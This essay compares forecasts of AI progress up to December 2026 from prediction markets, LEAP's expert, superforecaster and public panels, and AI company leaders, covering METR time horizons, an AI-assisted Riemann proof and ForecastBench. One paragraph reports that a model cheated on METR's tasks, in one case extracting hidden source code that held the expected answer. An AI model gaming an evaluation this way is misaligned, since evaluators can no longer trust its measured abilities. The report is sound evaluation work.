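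The best comparison of a market with experts concerns METR's time horizons, here the length of task that AI completes half the time. In about February 2026, the 32 traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* were giving these chances for the best model released by the end of August:

| Time horizon | Price |
|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 12% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 36% |
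| 16 hours or more | 21% |

In an informal poll around the same time, 12 METR staff members gave an average 68% chance that the figure would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 10 gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

The staff's forecast was much higher than the market's mainly because it covered four more months. The market's median was about 12.6 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every 5.2 months from GPT-5's 2.3 hours in August 2025. Continuing at that rate until December gives about 21 hours, close to the median of about 22 implied by the staff's two answers. METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so both forecasts were a little low.

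A trader had posted the staff poll on the market's page, so the market price may have partly reflected the staff's opinion. This makes the agreement between the poll and the price less impressive.

### Whose opinion a price reflects

No published study seems to have tested the calibration of Kalshi, Polymarket or Manifold on AI questions alone. The analysis of Metaculus described earlier covered only 56 AI questions and didn't test calibration. Establishing how well calibrated AI markets are would take a large study. To tell whether events priced at 80% happen 80% of the time and not 70%, a researcher would want about 64 independent markets near that price, and AI markets are seldom independent.

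Polymarket's 2026 Olympiad contract had 99 traders and about $6,000 of trading, an average of about $60 each. Nearly everyone who trades such a contract has sought it out, whereas a random sample of the public would include many people who had never heard of the Olympiad. Traders who stake more also have more influence, so one person with a few hundred dollars and a firm view can outweigh dozens of others. This may improve the forecast, but it makes the market less like a poll.

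Some traders may already know the outcome they are betting on. Fortune reported in January 2026 that a Polymarket user had made more than $400,000 from a bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, placed within 24 hours of the operation. Employees of an AI company could similarly bet on a release date they already know. Their advantage is smaller when the event is a year or more away. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought gold was "really unlikely in 2025".

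When a market's wording is disputed, a few people decide how it resolves. Kalshi leaves the decision to a staff member, according to an earlier *Mantic Monday*, while Polymarket can send a dispute to a vote of people who hold a particular cryptocurrency. Traders therefore have to forecast the ruling as well as the event.

For these reasons a retail market is a poor substitute for a survey of the public, even though most of its customers are amateurs. It is closer to a small panel of enthusiasts who can gain more influence by betting more. Manifold's high prices for Olympiad gold don't show that ordinary people foresaw it.

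Automated traders are increasingly common. One placed small orders on Manifold's 2025 Olympiad market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting founders who were selling AI forecasting by summer 2026. One told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed such stories, but they come from people with a product to sell, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs. He paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, which is cheap enough to run on thousands of contracts.

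Automated trading should make prices more accurate on most subjects, but AI progress may be an exception. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem before the end of the year. On 20 November, the day after his article appeared, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found the proof with the company's AI.

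## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against events up to December 2026

LEAP's panel forecast the chance of something like the Riemann proof more than a year before the proof appeared. The panel has also forecast the length of software tasks AI can complete, and when AI will predict world events better than superforecasters. Here are the panel's median forecasts and where each question stood in early December 2026.

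| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.1 hours in May; newer models probably higher |
| Year in which that length reaches 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | On trend, late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | August–September 2025 | 10% | Similar | Similar | Proof in November 2026, perhaps too late to count |
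| The same by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | 20% | Similar | Depends on when the prize body acts |
| Year in which AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Before late February 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

### The length of software tasks

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run a model six times on each task and pay skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. The evaluators then fit an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. The 50% horizon is much longer. In April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

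LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The latest value available for scoring is still 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that in October METR had no 80% figure for any newer frontier model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, but that is a 50% time horizon on a new and harder set of tasks.

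If 3.1 hours is still the official record on 31 December, the public's median forecast will have been the closest, with an error of 0.1 hours, compared with 0.3 for the experts and 0.4 for the superforecasters. But newer models can almost certainly do better. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally outperformed the early Mythos Preview. METR had too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

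OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also difficult to measure, because it cheated. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

The trend gives a rough idea of the missing figure. METR's fit to models released since 2023 has time horizons doubling about every 129 days, and METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes

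$$\log_2\frac{8}{3.1}\approx 1.4$$

doublings, or about 176 days, which points to the end of October 2026. The May result may have been unusually high for its date, so it is worth repeating the sum from April's 1.5 hours. That gives late February 2027. Either way, the superforecasters' 2028 looks about a year late, the experts' 2030 about three years late and the public's 2037 about ten.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 look low too. The record would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December. It grew at roughly that pace from 2019 to 2025, so the panel's medians fit the older trend better than the faster recent one. If the record doubled every 129 days, it would end the year between 6 and 11 hours.

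The half-hour difference between the groups' medians is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that fitting other reasonable curves would raise this figure by up to 100% for recent models. The May result could then be as high as 6.2 hours, well above every group's median.

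Forecasts of the 50% figure have been more accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reviewed her January forecast, made when the record was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March the record was 12 hours and the forecast seemed "much too conservative". November's 27 hours is close to the January median, but the harder tasks make this a loose comparison.

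A long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean AI can do office work of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons on real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. One objection is that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success at any length. But LEAP's question concerns METR's benchmark, so these figures don't affect the score.

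### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public, the superforecasters and every type of expert gave similar answers on mathematics for all three dates. Individual experts differed far more than the groups did. For 2027, a quarter of the experts said 3% or less and a tenth said 44.5% or more.

Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That record implies about a 4% chance each year that somebody solves one. For the 2.3 years from the survey to the end of 2027, and the 5.3 years to the end of 2030, this gives

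$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{By 2027: } & 1-e^{-0.04\times 2.3}\approx 9\%\\
\text{By 2030: } & 1-e^{-0.04\times 5.3}\approx 19\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

The experts' medians were 10% and 20%. These match the forecasts of someone who expected AI to help with any solution but not to make solutions come sooner. The experts' forecast was clearly above the historical rate only for 2040, at 60% against 46%.

Panelists with low forecasts also doubted that the current kind of AI could develop new mathematical concepts. One mathematician noted that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prize, had said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Panelists with high forecasts replied that mathematics suits AI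 because proofs can be checked, and that better versions of existing models would be enough.

The Riemann proof supports the more optimistic panelists' forecasts. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after he released it.

It is less clear whether LEAP will count the proof. One panelist noted that AI's contribution has to be something people probably couldn't have produced without it. Alpöge says that he guided the approach but that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof should meet that condition. The date is a bigger obstacle, because the Clay Institute's two-year rule means it can't award a prize before late November 2028. If LEAP waits for the prize, as many panelists assumed it would, the answer for 2027 will be "no".

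Even 2030 could be too early for an award. The only Millennium Prize so far was awarded more than seven years after the proof was published, and a similar delay here would last until late 2033. A computer-checked proof should take less time to verify, though the institute wrote its rules for proofs checked by people.

The table gives Brier scores under both readings of the question. Mayland is the superforecaster who had read the two-year rule.

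| Forecast | If the proof is enough | If LEAP waits for the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Experts, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Experts, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.64 if the prize comes by 2030, 0.04 if not |

Mayland's forecast is either the best or the worst for 2027, depending on a rule unrelated to AI. The experts' 10% was a poor forecast of what AI could do, though a tenth of the experts would score 0.31 or better.

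Neither reading shows which group understood AI and mathematics better, because the two groups' medians were almost the same. They differed more on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that LEAP also asked about. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the public expected 50%. Todd found that AI has already passed most of the panel's forecasts on hard mathematics tests, which suggests that the experts' higher figure will prove closer.

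A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), remains open. It requires an AI to solve a problem independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof, even if a peer-reviewed journal publishes it.

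### AI against the superforecasters

In a LEAP survey published on 23 February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on the ForecastBench test sooner than experts or the public did. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

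By July, AI had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning. The institute compared the system's accuracy with the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41 for the difference, which means that chance alone would often produce a difference that large. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

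Finding no difference in a test doesn't prove that there is none. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. LEAP asked when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, so its question isn't settled. If AI clearly wins in 2027, the superforecasters' median forecast will have been one year too late, the experts' three years and the public's six.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are serious. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have answered different, later questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but it agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

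Another objection, from a LEAP panelist, is that some AI system will eventually beat the target by luck because the institute keeps testing new ones. Suppose twenty systems are slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each independently has a 10% chance of scoring better. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

This is a good reason to distrust a single winning system, but a weaker reason to distrust the institute's early results in July, in which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from statistics. But many of those entries probably use similar models, so luck could have helped all of them at once.

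ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which should require more judgement. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that a system with good climate data can answer one of them, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, without much insight. It also objects that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they are shown. In an earlier analysis by the institute, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

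According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market price, and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than copying would have, and the superforecasters 4.67 points higher, but luck could explain either lead. An AI could therefore come close to the superforecasters on these questions by copying the market price.

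Metaculus avoids outdated comparisons by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. That margin wasn't statistically significant, whereas a year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points.

*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals had won every such comparison up to then, but most of those wins came against much weaker bots and are poor evidence about the latest ones. Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, are mixed. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own bot came 33rd out of 1,130, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered most of the questions. Alexander reports that another company's AI came third in that season's Cup, and judges that the best people and AI systems were in "a statistical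 dead heat".

On this evidence, the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks closest, although AI hasn't clearly outperformed them yet. Some of them gave early dates because they thought the test was easy for AI, and they expected a win to mean little. Their dates therefore reflected their view of the test as much as their view of AI, but LEAP had asked about that test.

### People who follow AI closely

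AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 413 people forecast that year's AI developments. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) summarises the results. The median forecast was about right for benchmark scores, too low for AI companies' revenue and too high for public attention to AI.

Anyone could take part, so the respondents were mostly people with a strong interest in AI. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were more accurate than those of the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but they had the advantages of forecasting only one year ahead and having seen several years of fast progress. Two-thirds of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which scored much higher than earlier models on mathematics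 and coding tests.

Progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was faster than the group expected, but some of the best forecasters expected too much on other benchmarks. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, did worst on a test of fixing software bugs, where he forecast more progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen also overestimated progress on a test of AI research tasks.

Kokotajlo and Larsen also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes far more capable than people within about three years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical forecasts with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the results show that forecasters could overestimate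 progress even when it was rapid.

Their view changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI and be better off. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

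The two results are compatible. The 75% figure comes from comparing a range of measurements with the scenario, while the five-month figure concerns only how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR thought Anthropic's overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Dates from company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. He expected this to take a year or a year and a half. That period ended around July 2026 without a solution. LEAP panelists who gave high forecasts often cited his statement as strong evidence. They were right to forecast above the median, but only because a different company produced a proof of a different problem.

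In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole, although Amodei said in the autumn that it was true within Anthropic. He had given a date but hadn't specified whose code he meant, which made his statement easy to defend afterwards. Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any individual person by around the end of 2025 was more clearly wrong.

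Sam Altman of OpenAI was more careful, writing in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. He gave no probability, so his forecast can't be scored. These examples are also only the statements people remember, which tend to be bold, so they can't show how accurate company leaders are in general.

### What a fast year does to the scores

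A year of fast progress favours people who always give high forecasts, whether or not they had good reasons. For example, if one year in four is fast, and a typical milestone has a 40% chance of being reached in a fast year and no chance in other years, someone who can't tell which kind of year is coming should forecast 10%. The table compares that person's average Brier score with the score of someone who always forecasts 40%.

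| Forecast | Fast year | Other years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The person who says 40% does better in the fast year but twice as badly over the long run, so 2026 alone can't show that forecasters who expected less were badly calibrated. The case against them is that forecasts were repeatedly too low. Hypermind's forecasters were too low in 2022, the XPT's participants were too low about the 2025 Olympiad, and LEAP's experts were too low about the Riemann proof. That would be an unlucky run if only one year in four were fast, so it is more likely that many forecasters underestimated how common fast years would be.

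LEAP's superforecasters gave the earliest dates for eight-hour software tasks and for ForecastBench, but the lowest forecasts for robotaxis. They seem to have been close on all three, which general optimism about AI would not explain. However, they answered the questions on software tasks and ForecastBench several months after the one on robotaxis, when they had seen more evidence of progress.

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The 2026 survey closed on 25 January, before any of the year's largest advances. If the participants with earlier dates score much better this time, it will be hard to tell whether they understood AI better or whether the year happened to match their expectation of fast progress.
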